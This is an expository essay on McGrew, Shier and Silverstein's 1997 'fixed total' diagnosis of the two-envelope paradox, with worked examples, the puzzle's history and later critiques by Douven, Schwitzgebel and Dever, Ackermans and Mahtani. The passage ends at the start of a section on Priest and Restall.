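# McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's proposed resolution of the two-envelope paradox

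## The argument for always switching

The two-envelope paradox, or exchange paradox, is a puzzle in probability theory and decision theory. A player has two identical-looking sealed envelopes and knows that one holds twice as much money as the other. The player picks one at random and may then swap it for the other for free. Swapping seems pointless, since everything the player knows about one envelope is equally true of the other. Yet a short calculation seems to show that, whichever envelope the player picked, the other is worth 25 per cent more on average.

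Almost everyone who writes about the calculation thinks it is wrong, but they disagree about where the mistake is. In 1997 the philosophers Timothy McGrew, David Shier and Harry Silverstein offered an answer in *The Two-Envelope Paradox Resolved*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*.

The calculation turns on expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The switching argument runs as follows:

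1. Let x be the amount in the chosen envelope.
2. The other envelope holds either 2x or x/2.
3. The player picked at random, so each of these has probability 1/2.
4. The expected value of the other envelope is therefore 0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × x/2 = 1.25x.
5. Since 1.25x is more than x, the player should switch.

Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, give an example in which the chosen envelope holds £2. The other must hold £1 or £4, which average £2.50. The argument assumes that the player values money in proportion to its amount, so that winning £2 is twice as good as winning £1.

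The conclusion cannot be right. If the player had picked the other envelope, the same five steps would have recommended the one now in hand, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* points out, choosing an envelope cannot be a reason to prefer the other one. After switching, the player can also give the new amount a new letter, repeat the calculation and switch back, and so on for ever. Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, includes this regress in the argument and ends with a contradiction, because opening either envelope is more rational than swapping for ever. Douven (2007), in *A Three-Step Solution to the Two-Envelope Paradox*, gives the second envelope to a colleague. Both people can then run the argument and expect a trade to increase their money by a quarter, although a trade only moves money from one to the other.

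Resolving the paradox requires explaining what went wrong in the steps, and Gill stresses that a proof that switching is pointless does not do this. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, reports that writers on the paradox also expect a diagnosis to explain why this argument fails when very similar ones succeed. Speaks (2008) gives one of these similar arguments in a teaching handout, *The two-envelope paradox*. Suppose a player can exchange 20 dollars for an envelope with an even chance of holding 40 dollars or 10. The envelope's expected value is 25 dollars, so a player who cares only about the average should take it. This reasoning is sound, although it uses the same arithmetic as step 4.

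### A worked example

A small example with definite amounts makes the weak points easier to see. Suppose the player is sure that the envelopes hold either £10 and £20 or £20 and £40, and gives each pair a probability of 1/2. These probabilities, assigned before anyone opens an envelope, are the player's prior. This prior is proper, meaning its probabilities add up to 1. Picking an envelope at random then splits each pair into two equally likely cases.

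| Chosen envelope | Other envelope | Probability | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £20 | 1/4 | +£10 |
| £20 | £10 | 1/4 | −£10 |
| £20 | £40 | 1/4 | +£20 |
| £40 | £20 | 1/4 | −£20 |

The expected value of the chosen envelope is (£10 + £20 + £20 + £40) / 4, or £22.50. The other envelope has the same expected value, so the expected gain from switching is zero.

A conditional expectation is the expected value of a quantity given that some event has occurred. If the player has picked the smaller amount, the chosen envelope holds £10 or £20, and its conditional expectation is £15. If the player has picked the larger, it holds £20 or £40, and its conditional expectation is £30. The event can also be that the chosen envelope holds a particular amount. If it holds £20, the other envelope holds £10 or £40 with equal probability, so the other envelope's conditional expectation is £25.

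Step 4 uses x for the same amount in both halves of the sum, but the player holds the smaller amount in the first half, 0.5 × 2x, and the larger in the second, 0.5 × x/2. In the example, the chosen envelope holds £15 on average in the first case and £30 in the second. With those figures, the sum becomes 0.5 × £30 + 0.5 × £15 = £22.50, which is also what the chosen envelope is worth, so switching has no advantage.

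The probabilities in step 3 can also be challenged. The random pick guarantees that the player is as likely to hold the smaller amount as the larger, but not that "double" and "half" are equally likely at each value of x. In the example they are equally likely only at £20. A player with £10 is certain to double it by switching, and a player with £40 is certain to lose half. Even the result at £20 depends on the prior. If the player had thought the pair of £10 and £20 three times as likely as the other pair, a player holding £20 would have only a 1/4 chance of finding £40 in the other envelope. That envelope would be worth £17.50 on average, so the player should keep the £20. Clark and Shackel describe the fallacy in terms of pairs: "x here and 2x there" is as likely as "2x here and x there", but it does not follow that "x here and 2x there" is as likely as "x here and x/2 there".

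According to Gill, philosophers tend to find the mistake in the amounts and statisticians in the probabilities, because they disagree about what step 4 is meant to compute. Philosophers usually read it as the unconditional expected value of the other envelope, in which case the probabilities of 1/2 are correct and the amounts paired with them are wrong. Statisticians usually read it as the expected value of the other envelope given that the chosen one holds x, in which case the amounts 2x and x/2 are correct and the probabilities are wrong.

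Gill also shows that both complaints rest on the fact that the amount in the chosen envelope and whether it is the larger one are not independent. Learning that the envelope is the larger one raises the amount a player should expect in it, and learning the amount can change the probability that it is the larger one. Because it is unclear which quantity the switching argument is meant to compute, Gill thinks it futile to look for the one faulty step. That seems right about the bare argument, but a diagnosis could still be correct about one natural reading of it. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's diagnosis, which concerns what x stands for, belongs with the philosophers' reading.

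### Closed and opened envelopes

So far the player has decided without looking inside, which is the closed version of the problem. In the opened version, the player sees the amount in the chosen envelope before deciding.

In the closed version, the player has exactly the same information about both envelopes, so there is no reason to prefer either. Since this answer is known in advance, the only task is to find the error in the argument for switching. In the opened version, the answer is not known in advance, because the amount found can be informative. In the worked example, a player who finds £10 should switch. A player who finds £20 should also switch, for an average gain of £5, but one who finds £40 should not. This policy yields £27.50 on average, against £22.50 for a player who never looks. Switching is therefore sometimes better, and the error is the claim that it is better at every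 amount.

Douven reports a consensus that the opened version calls for distinguishing the probability of "double" before the player looks from its probability afterwards. Douven argues that this remedy cannot simply carry over to the closed version, where the player has observed nothing. Looking also breaks the symmetry between two players, since each then knows something the other does not. Douven takes McGrew, Shier and Silverstein to be dealing with the closed version, and their proposal should first be judged by that version.

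The versions are connected, however. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, an unpublished analysis from 1994, Chalmers starts with a player who opens an envelope and finds 100 dollars. The player reasons that the other envelope holds 200 or 50 and is worth 125. This reasoning doesn't depend on the figure of 100, so the player could have gone through it before opening anything. If switching would be right whatever the envelope turned out to hold, it seems that the player may as well switch without looking. Speaks calls the principle behind this "inference from an unknown": if some piece of information would make an act rational no matter what it turned out to be, the act is rational already.

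The principle, though plausible, can support opposite conclusions here. Suppose somebody opens the envelope that the player did *not* choose and finds 20 dollars. By the same reasoning, the player's own envelope now has an expected value of 25 dollars, so the player should keep it. That holds for any amount in the other envelope, so by inference from an unknown the player should keep the chosen envelope without anyone opening either. Neither argument applies to the worked example, because £40 is an exception where the player should not switch. Much of the literature concerns whether every reasonable prior contains such an exception.

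### From neckties to *Analysis*

An earlier version of the puzzle, without envelopes, appears in *Mathematical Recreations*, from the early 1940s, by the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik. Two people each claim to have the finer necktie. A third person judges between them, and the winner must give his tie to the loser. Each reasons that he may lose a tie whose worth he knows but may also win a better one, so the game favours him. Kraitchik restated the problem with purses, where the person with more pennies hands them all over. He answered that if neither purse can hold more than some fixed number of pennies and all cases are equally probable, each player's possible gains match the possible losses. Martin Gardner, who retold the puzzle in *Aha! Gotcha* in 1982, complained that this does not explain what is wrong with the players' reasoning, and admitted that he had found no simple way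 to explain it either.

Another early relative of the paradox comes from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger and appears in J. E. Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953). It uses an infinite pack of cards in which one card has 0 and 1 on its two sides, ten have 1 and 2, a hundred have 2 and 3, and so on. Two players look at opposite sides of a card, and the one who sees the higher number wins. If a player sees a number above 0, ten times as many cards have the next higher number on the back as have the next lower one. Both players therefore put their chance of winning at one in eleven. Littlewood called the pack a "monstrous hypothesis", with good reason, since no proper prior corresponds to drawing a card from it at random.

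Envelopes replaced neckties and purses in the late 1980s, in work by the statistician Sandy Zabell and the economist Barry Nalebuff. In *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener* (1989), Nalebuff reviewed the solutions readers had sent to his puzzle column. He credited Zabell with the first solution, which rejects the assumption that gain and loss are equally likely whatever the player sees. The most common reply from readers, however, was that the total is a fixed sum Z once the envelopes are out. Each player is equally likely to have a third or two thirds of Z, so each envelope is worth Z/2 on average and there is no reason to trade.

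Nalebuff accepted that this explained why nobody should trade before opening the envelopes. He found it incomplete because his puzzle was about players who had already looked, and it did not show where their reasoning went wrong. Both the appeal to the fixed total and this objection to it were in print eight years before McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's paper.

The discussion in *Analysis* began in 1994 with two short papers printed back to back. In one of them, *The Two Envelope 'Paradox'*, Jackson, Menzies and Oppy assumed that the world contains only a finite amount of money. As Chalmers summarises their case, the sums must come from some probability distribution, and if that distribution has an upper limit, a player who holds a large enough amount is likely to lose by switching. This deals with real envelopes, but a puzzle about expected values can be posed without real money, and so without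 an upper limit.

Castell and Batens (1994), in *The Two Envelope Paradox*, therefore took up the infinite case. They argued that the paradoxical reasoning requires a prior whose probabilities do not add up to 1. Chalmers found a slip in their proof. Suppose the smaller sum is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and the chosen envelope holds about 100. Castell and Batens' formula makes 200 and 50 equally likely in the other envelope, whereas 200 is in fact twice as likely. (Chosen amounts between 100 and 102, say, can come from smaller sums between 100 and 102 or from smaller sums between 50 and 51, and the first range is twice as wide.)

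Both the proof and its conclusion were mistaken. In *The two-envelope paradox*, Broome (1995) described proper priors that still generate the paradox. He connected it with the older St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with only finite prizes has an infinite expected value, and judged that nobody had yet solved the two-envelope paradox satisfactorily.

Two years later the journal returned to the subject with three consecutive papers in volume 57. Scott and Scott, in *What's in the Two Envelope Paradox?*, and Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations*, pursued the infinite case. A few pages earlier, McGrew, Shier and Silverstein objected that the switching argument's use of x treats the amount in the chosen envelope as fixed, when the fixed amount is the total.

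## The authors' diagnosis: the total is fixed, not the amount in hand

The central passage of McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's paper is on its second page, and Douven quotes it. They suppose that the two envelopes together hold 3x. In step 1, x was the amount in the chosen envelope, but here it is the smaller of the two amounts. A player who picked the smaller amount therefore has x, and one who picked the larger has 2x. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein object that in the switching argument, the chosen envelope holds "the same fixed amount whether it is the higher or the lower envelope". If the total is fixed, it cannot hold the same amount in both cases.

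### One pair of envelopes

Suppose the envelopes hold $10 and $20. The player knows only that one amount is double the other. Switching gains $10 if the player picked the $10 envelope and loses $10 if the player picked the $20 one. A random pick makes these cases equally likely, so the expected gain from switching is zero.

The switching argument gives a different answer because x keeps the same value throughout. If x is $10, "double" means finding $20, a gain of $10, and "half" means finding $5, a loss of $5. But neither envelope holds $5. A player who loses by switching has $20 in hand and loses $10. Setting x at $20 does not help, because "double" then means finding $40, which neither envelope holds.

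| | If the player holds the smaller amount | If the player holds the larger amount | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What switching really does | +$10 | −$10 | $0 |
| With x kept at $10 | +$10 | −$5 | +$2.50 |
| With x kept at $20 | +$20 | −$10 | +$5 |

Each of the two mistaken rows combines one result these envelopes can produce with one they cannot. If x is $10, the gain is correct but the loss is too small, and if x is $20, the loss is correct but the gain is too large. Either way, the mistake makes switching look better than it is by a quarter of x.

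Tsikogiannopoulos (2014), in *Variations on the Two Envelopes Problem*, gives the same diagnosis for a game with two fixed amounts. Ackermans describes a related mistake in step 5, where the player compares 1.25x with x as if x were both the amount in the chosen envelope and its expected value. If the player knows that the envelopes hold $50 and $100, the expected value of the chosen one is $75, which neither envelope contains.

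### The fixed-total calculation

The remedy is to work out the gain from switching while holding constant the sum of money in the two envelopes. Call this the fixed-total calculation, and call the sum T. One envelope holds T/3 and the other 2T/3. If the player has the smaller amount, switching gains T/3, and if the player has the larger, switching loses T/3. The expected gain is therefore

(1/2)(T/3) − (1/2)(T/3) = 0.

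If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, the total T is $30, and the player gains or loses T/3, or $10, by switching. The player doesn't need to know T, because the expected gain is zero whatever T is.

The same calculation works with quantities other than the total. Graham Priest and Greg Restall (2003) use the smaller amount, n, in an analysis that Hoffmann (2022) sets out and tries to complete in *Rationality applied*. Each envelope then holds n or 2n with equal probability, so each has an expected value of 3n/2. One could also use the difference between the two amounts, which the player either gains or loses by switching. All three quantities stay the same whichever envelope the player picks, but the amount in the chosen envelope does not. "The total is fixed" is therefore best read as shorthand for "the pair of amounts is fixed".

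The switching argument uses an amount-in-hand calculation, which holds constant the unknown amount in the chosen envelope. Its disagreement with the fixed-total calculation does not show which of the two is mistaken. Preferring the fixed-total calculation just because it gives the expected answer would be circular, and Douven credits McGrew, Shier and Silverstein with seeing that they needed an independent reason. Nalebuff's readers had already offered the fixed-total calculation in 1989. On Douven's account, the 1997 paper adds a reason for using it, based on the order of events in the game. Both envelopes contain their money before the player picks one, so the pick decides which share of the total the player gets but cannot change the total.

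### When the amount in hand comes first

If that reason is a good one, changing the order of events should change which calculation is correct. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein describe a case in which somebody first settles the amount in the player's envelope, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether the other envelope will hold twice or half as much. The total now depends on the amount in the player's envelope and on the coin, and they say the player may treat the amount in hand as fixed.

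Nalebuff had used this procedure in his 1989 column. Someone puts money in an envelope for a player called Ali, then secretly tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put double or half that amount in a second envelope, for a player called Baba. If Ali has $10, Baba has $20 or $5 with equal probability, so Baba's envelope is worth $12.50 on average. Ali's expected gain from swapping is therefore $2.50, as in the switching argument. The odds are the same whatever the first amount, so the reasoning works for any sum, and Ali need not look inside to know that the swap is favourable.

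In this case, the fixed-total calculation is the one that fails. If the coin favours Baba, the total is $30 and Ali gains a third of it, $10. If it does not, the total is $15 and Ali loses a third of it, $5. Someone who wrote T for both totals would conclude that the gain and the loss cancel out, making the same kind of mistake as the player who writes x for both $10 and $20.

In Nalebuff's puzzle, Baba reasons as Ali does and also expects to gain 25 per cent. But Ali's amount was set first. If Ali's envelope contains $10, Baba either holds $20 and loses $10 by trading, or holds $5 and gains $5, which is an average loss of $2.50. So the 1997 diagnosis explains why Ali's calculation is sound before anybody looks and Baba's is not. Nalebuff also finds the mistake in Baba's reasoning but, like Zabell, attributes it to the probabilities. He adds that Ali can count on the full 25 per cent only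 if Baba is always willing to trade, because a trade in his game needs both players' consent. This complication doesn't arise in the 1997 paper, where the player alone decides whether to swap.

A version by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, which Tyler (2014) quotes in *The Two-Envelope Problem*, shows that the coin does not make the difference. One envelope contains a randomly determined sum and the other contains twice or half that sum, depending on a fair coin, but the player then receives one of the two at random. This is one of five ways of preparing and handing out the envelopes that Tyler distinguishes in a master's thesis in operations research. If the first envelope filled holds $10, and the player knows the procedure but has not looked inside, the average gains are as follows.

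| Amount in the second envelope | Envelope the player receives | Average gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| Double or half the first, by coin | Either, at random | $0 |
| Double the first | Either, at random | $0 |
| Half the first | Either, at random | $0 |
| Double or half the first, by coin | The first | +$2.50 |
| Double or half the first, by coin | The second | −$2.50 |

In the top row, the pair is either $10 and $20 or $10 and $5. Within each pair, the player is as likely to have the larger amount as the smaller, so the gains and losses cancel. Switching pays only in the fourth row, which is Ali's position and the 1997 paper's contrast case. The fifth row is Baba's position. The amount-in-hand calculation is right only if the player knows that their envelope is the one whose amount was chosen first.

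Philosophers disagree about whether the puzzle specifies how the envelopes are filled and chosen. Hoffmann reports that Priest and Restall match three forms of reasoning about the envelopes with different mechanisms, and argue that the puzzle's basic description allows all three. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's diagnosis requires a more definite reading, in which the player picks at random from two envelopes that already contain their money. The usual wording supports this reading, because it presents the player with two sealed envelopes before asking for a choice, and nothing in it suggests that anyone fills the second envelope based on the one the player chose.

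### In what sense the amount in hand is not fixed

The amount in hand is also fixed in the sense that the envelope is sealed and the money inside does not change while the player thinks. For the diagnosis to be right, "fixed" has to mean, more narrowly, that the amount is the same in both of the cases the player is comparing.

The player can compare the two possible outcomes of switching in two ways. The first keeps the pair of envelopes fixed and supposes that the player picked either the smaller or the larger amount, so the total is the same in both cases but the amount in hand differs. The second keeps the amount in hand fixed and supposes that the other envelope holds either double or half, so the total differs. With $10 in hand, the total is $30 in one case and $15 in the other. The random pick guarantees even chances only in the first comparison, but the switching argument applies them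 to the amounts in the second.

Ackermans similarly separates two readings of x. On the first, x varies from case to case, as the amount in hand does when the player imagines having picked the other envelope. On the second, x is a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possibility under consideration. It then names the sum actually in the chosen envelope, whatever that is, and the player considers only two possibilities, that the other envelope holds 2x and that it holds x/2.

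McGrew, Shier and Silverstein seem to be objecting to the second reading, since they refer to one "fixed amount" in both cases. Tyler says in passing that they call the observed amount a rigid designator, but he also attributes the term to two other writers in the same clause and does not explain how any of them uses it. On this reading, Ackermans accepts 1.25x as a correct expected value for the two possibilities considered, but objects to using it for the decision because the player has left out the uncertainty about x itself. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein reject the calculation one step earlier, at the assumption that x is the same in both cases.

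### Looking inside, priors and infinite expectations

Later writers classify the paper in different ways. Ackermans, like Douven, places it with the closed version, among early discussions of the original argument. Ackermans also lists papers on the opened version and on the infinite version, in which the amounts have no upper limit and each envelope has an infinite expected value, but includes this paper in neither list.

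Hoffmann, on the other hand, lists the paper among "Bayesian replies", with work by Zabell, Nalebuff, Broome, and Clark and Shackel. He uses the term for replies whose authors think the puzzle omits necessary information about how somebody chose the amounts, and who therefore specify the possible amounts and their probabilities. Given these probabilities, a player who opens an envelope can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to work out how likely the other envelope is to hold more.

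The label has some basis, since in the contrast case the right decision does depend on how the envelopes were filled. But the passage on the fixed total needs no prior. It applies to any one pair of amounts, and the only probability it uses is the even chance of picking either envelope. Hoffmann cites the paper in a list without describing its argument, so the citation is weak evidence that the authors used a prior.

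A puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan, which Hoffmann discusses separately, suggests that the diagnosis does not depend on probabilities. Smullyan argues for two incompatible propositions. The first is that the amount the player will gain by trading, if there is a gain, is greater than the amount the player will lose, if there is a loss. To prove it, he calls the amount in hand A, so the possible gain is A and the possible loss is A/2. The second is that the two amounts are equal, since each is the difference between the amounts in the envelopes. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's point can be applied unchanged to the first proof. With $10 and $20 in the envelopes, A is $10 if the player gains and $20 if the player loses. The gain of A and the loss of A/2 are then both $10, which agrees with the second proposition. Smullyan's puzzle involves no probabilities, so a reply that depended on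 a prior would not apply to it.

Of these writers, only Douven describes what McGrew, Shier and Silverstein argue. He quotes the passage on p. 29 and paraphrases the coin-toss case without giving figures. He mentions neither a prior nor an infinite expectation in the quotation or the paraphrase, and none of the other writers reports that the paper discusses them. So there is no good basis for crediting the authors with an argument from a proper prior or a separate treatment of the infinite case.

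The same is true of the opened version, where the passage would not be enough anyway. A player who opens an envelope and finds $10 does not know whether the total is $30 or $15, so the gain and the loss no longer cancel automatically. The right decision depends on the prior, as in the earlier £20 example.

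## Does fixing the total explain the error?

McGrew, Shier and Silverstein object that the amount in the chosen envelope differs between the two cases the switching argument compares. Douven finds this objection appealing but thinks it is at most part of an explanation, because the amount can also differ in a calculation that gives the right answer. Suppose the player knows that the two amounts differ by $1, rather than that one is double the other. If the chosen envelope holds a dollars, the other holds a + 1 or a − 1 with equal probability, so the expected gain from switching is correctly zero.

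Yet a has the same defect as x, because it stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $11, the player has $10 when switching gains and $11 when it loses. If a is kept at $10 in both cases, the loss leaves the player with $9, which neither envelope holds. The calculation is therefore illegitimate by the standard of the 1997 paper, but its answer is correct. Douven argues that nothing McGrew, Shier and Silverstein say explains the difference between the two games.

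### Douven's remedy

Douven's own solution uses the colleague who holds the other envelope. It starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution. The player and the colleague each have an even chance of holding the larger amount, and both value money in proportion to its amount, so their expected gains from trading should be equal.

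Calculating both expected gains from the amount in the player's envelope violates this principle. The player expects to gain a quarter of that amount and the colleague expects to lose a quarter of it, although they face the same probabilities and value money in the same way. Calculating from the total gives both an expected gain of zero. Douven needs only the claim that, other things being equal, a calculation that respects the symmetry is preferable to one that doesn't, so the principle need not be a strict law.

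Symmetry alone allows both players to expect the same positive gain, as they do when each applies the switching argument to their own envelope. Douven rules this out because the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the two expected gains are equal and sum to zero, both must be zero.

This remedy gives the right verdict on the $1 game, where calculating from the amount in hand gives both the player and the colleague an expected gain of zero and so breaks no symmetry. It also does not apply to the coin-toss case, because the player whose envelope was filled first is not in the same position as the other player. But it shows only that an expected gain of 25 per cent cannot be right. It does not explain why the varying amount causes an error under doubling but not when the difference is $1.

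### What separates the two games

A short calculation shows why. Let S be the average amount in hand if the player holds the smaller amount, and L the average if the player holds the larger. Under doubling, switching gains S on average in the first case and loses half of L in the second, so the expected gain is

0.5 × S − 0.5 × L/2 = 0.5S − 0.25L.

Because the player picks at random, each pair of amounts is as likely when the player holds the smaller amount as when the player holds the larger. The larger amount in every pair is twice the smaller, so L is twice S and the expected gain from switching is zero. In the earlier example with pairs of £10 and £20 or £20 and £40, S is £15 and L is £30, so the possible gain adds £7.50 to the expected gain and the possible loss subtracts £7.50. The switching argument uses x for both S and L, which gives an expected gain of 0.25x.

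In the $1 game, the gain from switching is (a + 1) − a, or $1, and the loss is also $1. The amount in hand cancels out, so it does not matter that this amount is $1 higher when switching loses than when switching gains.

The value of the other envelope also shows the contrast. With a $1 difference, that value is 0.5 × (S + 1) + 0.5 × (L − 1), or 0.5S + 0.5L. S and L count equally, so replacing both with their average changes nothing. Under doubling, the value is 0.5 × 2S + 0.5 × L/2, or S + 0.25L, so S counts four times as much as L. Replacing both with their average of £22.50 overstates S by £7.50 and understates L by the same amount, but the error in S counts four times as much. The other envelope then seems to be worth about £28.13 when it is worth £22.50.

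The switching argument therefore goes wrong for two reasons together. The amount in hand is higher on average in one case than in the other, and the argument multiplies it by 2 in one case and by 1/2 in the other. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein identify only the first reason in their passage on the fixed total, so Douven is right that their explanation is incomplete.

Treating the amount in hand as fixed is still a mistake in the $1 game, although comparing averages doesn't reveal it. The mistake shows up under a different decision rule. Langtry (2004), in *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox*, describes a cautious player who will not assign probabilities and follows the maximin rule, choosing the act whose worst outcome is best. If the chosen envelope holds x, keeping it guarantees x while switching could leave only x/2, so the player should keep it. If the other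 envelope holds y, the same reasoning favours switching. If the total is z, the worst outcome of either act is z/3, so the player has no reason to prefer one.

The same conflict arises when the amounts differ by $1. A player holding $a is sure of $a by keeping but could end up with $(a − 1) by switching, so the maximin rule seems to favour keeping. A player who starts from the amount in the other envelope reaches the opposite conclusion. Yet if the envelopes hold $10 and $11, the worst outcome is $10 either way. So McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's criticism does apply to Douven's game, where the mistake happens not to change the expected gain.

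### Which unknowns can stand in a calculation

Philosophers have since looked for a general rule for distinguishing safe calculations from unsafe ones. In *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004) ask when a person may use one letter for an unknown amount instead of listing every value it could have. They require that the unknown have the same conditional expectation in every case in the calculation, and that the payoff in each case be a linear function of the unknown (a multiple of it plus a constant).

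When a payoff is linear in an unknown, its average in each case depends only on the unknown's average in that case. If the unknown's average is the same in every case, one letter can stand for it throughout. Under doubling, the amount in hand doesn't meet this condition, because its average is S when the player holds the smaller amount and L when the player holds the larger. The smaller amount does meet it, because its average is the same whichever envelope the player picked.

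Schwitzgebel and Dever's later paper, *The Two Envelope Paradox and Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* (2008), gives an example where the same mistake is easier to see. An envelope is equally likely to hold $1, $2, $10 or $20. One wager pays double the amount if it is $1 or $2, and the amount itself otherwise. The other pays double only if the amount is $10 or $20. Someone who calls the amount X will value both wagers at 0.5 × X + 0.5 × 2X, or 1.5X. In fact the first is worth $9 and the second $15.75, because doubling a large amount adds much more than doubling a small one.

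The condition about linear payoffs is also necessary. Suppose a coin toss puts $10 in an envelope on heads, and either $0 or $20, with equal probability, on tails. The average is $10 in both cases. A first wager pays the amount on heads and its square on tails, and a second pays the square on heads and the amount on tails. Both seem to be worth 0.5X + 0.5X², which is $55 when X is $10. The second wager is worth $55, but the first is worth $105, because it has a one in four chance of paying $400.

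Schwitzgebel and Dever's rule does not require the unknown to be fixed. In one of their games, a player who tosses heads draws a card marked 0, 2 or 4 and wins half that number of dollars. A player who tosses tails draws a card marked 1 or 3 and wins two dollars more than the number. The number is never the same in the two cases, but it averages 2 in both. If X is the number on the card, the calculation 0.5 × X/2 + 0.5 × (X + 2) gives 0.75X + 1, which correctly comes to $2.50 when X takes its average value of 2. Schwitzgebel and Dever use this example against a requirement they attribute to Priest and Restall, that the unknown have the same actual value in both cases. The example would count equally against the 1997 paper if McGrew, Shier and Silverstein meant their point about a "fixed amount" as a general rule.

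The rule gives the right result in both situations that McGrew, Shier and Silverstein contrast. If someone settles the amount in hand before tossing the coin, its average is the same for heads and tails, so 1.25x is correct. If the player picks at random from two filled envelopes, 1.25x is incorrect. The rule also permits Douven's calculation for the $1 game, because Schwitzgebel and Dever make an exception for payoffs that don't depend on the unknown, and a gain or loss of exactly $1 doesn't.

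Anna Mahtani's book *The Objects of Credence* (2024) proposes a similar rule for decision tables, which list the payoff of each act in each possible case. As quoted in Fusco's *Diagonal decision theory* (2024), the rule is that a table should describe each outcome so that the agent's expectation of its value "is the same" under each event. "The amount in my envelope" breaks this rule because a player who learned that it was the smaller amount would expect it to be lower.

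Ackermans objects that whether a description passes Mahtani's test depends on how the table divides up the possibilities. Any description passes automatically if the table has a single column covering every possibility. Even "the amount in hand" can also pass if the expectations are infinite.

To avoid these problems, Ackermans proposes a condition called ratio commensurability. Suppose a player measures the amounts in the two envelopes, A and B, in some unit Z, and compares the average of A/Z with the average of B/Z. The comparison is reliable if there is some way of dividing the possibilities into cases that meets two requirements:

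- within each case, both ratios are constant;
- Z has the same conditional expectation z in every case, and z is finite and not zero.

Within each case, the average of A is then the constant ratio A/Z times z. Adding up the cases shows that the average of A is z times the average of A/Z, and the same holds for B. So the envelope with the higher average ratio also has the higher average amount of money.

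A single column no longer passes, because the ratio of the other envelope to the chosen one is sometimes 2 and sometimes 1/2. The cases have to separate holding the smaller amount from holding the larger. In the example with two possible pairs, the units then have these averages:

| Unit | Average if the player holds the smaller amount | Average if the player holds the larger amount |
|---|---|---|
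| Total in both envelopes | £45 | £45 |
| Smaller amount | £15 | £15 |
| Amount in hand | £15 | £30 |
| Amount in the other envelope | £30 | £15 |

The total passes the test, because the chosen envelope holds half of it on average, and half of £45 is the correct £22.50. The amount in hand fails, as it does for any prior with finite expectations. This supports McGrew, Shier and Silverstein's preference for the total and gives a better reason for it. The total is safe to use because its expected value is the same whether the player holds the smaller or the larger amount.

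Ackermans's condition is sufficient for a reliable comparison but not necessary. It can't be used to settle Douven's $1 game, where the ratio of a + 1 to a changes with a. Schwitzgebel and Dever's rule is more useful there. It also excludes the single-column table in the example, because it requires linear payoffs and a player with £20 might find either £10 or £40.

Cassell (2025), in *Review of The Objects of Credence*, and Fusco both responded to Mahtani's book. Fusco points out that "the envelope I actually have" refers to the envelope with the smaller amount in some possibilities and the one with the larger amount in others. Fusco argues that the player should value the outcome in each possibility according to what the phrase refers to there, a method adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Keeping and switching are then both worth 1.5x, where x is the smaller amount.

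Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, answers that the player surely knows the phrase refers to the envelope in their hand, and doesn't know only how much money it holds. This seems right. Fusco's sum is also the familiar calculation with the smaller amount, so only the linguistic argument for it is new, and Mahtani disputes that argument.

### When x names one definite sum

In the rules above, the unknown can have different values in different possibilities. But if x is a rigid designator, it names the sum actually in the chosen envelope, so the amount in hand is by definition the same whether the other envelope holds 2x or x/2.

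The 1997 diagnosis is much weaker against this version, because a player who uses x as a name is not holding the total fixed. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein can still say that the player picks at random between two envelopes with one total, but they need a further argument to show why the player is wrong to compare a total of 3x with a total of 1.5x.

Terence Horgan thinks the mistake lies in how the player uses the result. As Langtry explains Horgan's view, ordinary expected utility uses amounts that the player can identify, such as "$10", while "nonstandard" expected utility uses a name like x for an amount that the player cannot identify. Horgan accepts 1.25x as a correct nonstandard expected utility but denies that a rational player must maximise it. He proposed a principle for when nonstandard expected utility can guide a decision, but later found it inadequate in several respects. Fusco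 objects that a ban on names like x would be too strict, since someone who had lost track of the date could no longer reason about what to do "today".

Langtry denies that the result is an expected utility of any kind. If people buy lottery tickets with no idea how large the prize is, the expected value of buying a ticket is not 100 times greater when the prize turns out to be $10,000 than when it turns out to be $100. Likewise, the expected value of keeping an envelope cannot depend on an amount the player knows nothing about. Langtry concludes that neither keeping nor switching has an expected value here. Schwitzgebel and Dever disagree, and imagine a player who has a trustworthy list of the probability of every amount from one cent to $20 trillion. The expected value exists for that player, so Langtry's argument is convincing only for a player with no opinion about the likely amounts.

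Katz and Olin make a different criticism in *A Tale of Two Envelopes* (2007), arguing that the two states the player considers do not exhaust the possibilities. Langtry argues similarly that, if x is a particular sum, the envelope might, for all the player knows, hold one cent less.

Ackermans agrees that the player has ignored relevant uncertainty, but adds that ignoring uncertainty is sometimes harmless. Someone who doesn't know who the President of the European Commission is can still consider just two possibilities, that the President is a woman and that the President is not. The harm depends on whether the missing information affects the decision. It does here, because a player with a large amount has more to lose by switching than a player with a small amount has to gain.

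Ackermans gives a test for when a player can safely pretend that an unknown quantity has one particular value. The resulting amounts must be in the same ratio as the true averages. In the example, the true averages for the chosen envelope are £15 and £30, a ratio of one to two. Pretending that the total is £30 gives £10 and £20, which are in the same ratio. Pretending that the amount in hand is £20 gives £20 in both cases, which fails the test. McGrew, Shier and Silverstein therefore recommend fixing the right quantity, the total, for this version too, but their reason is not enough to show that fixing the amount in hand is wrong.

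### Does it matter how someone filled the envelopes?

In *Envelopes and Indifference*, Priest and Restall (2008) trace the conflicting answers to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should have equal probabilities if there is no reason to favour any of them. A player can apply this rule to three descriptions of the choice. Hoffmann sets out each description along with the way of filling the envelopes that makes it correct.

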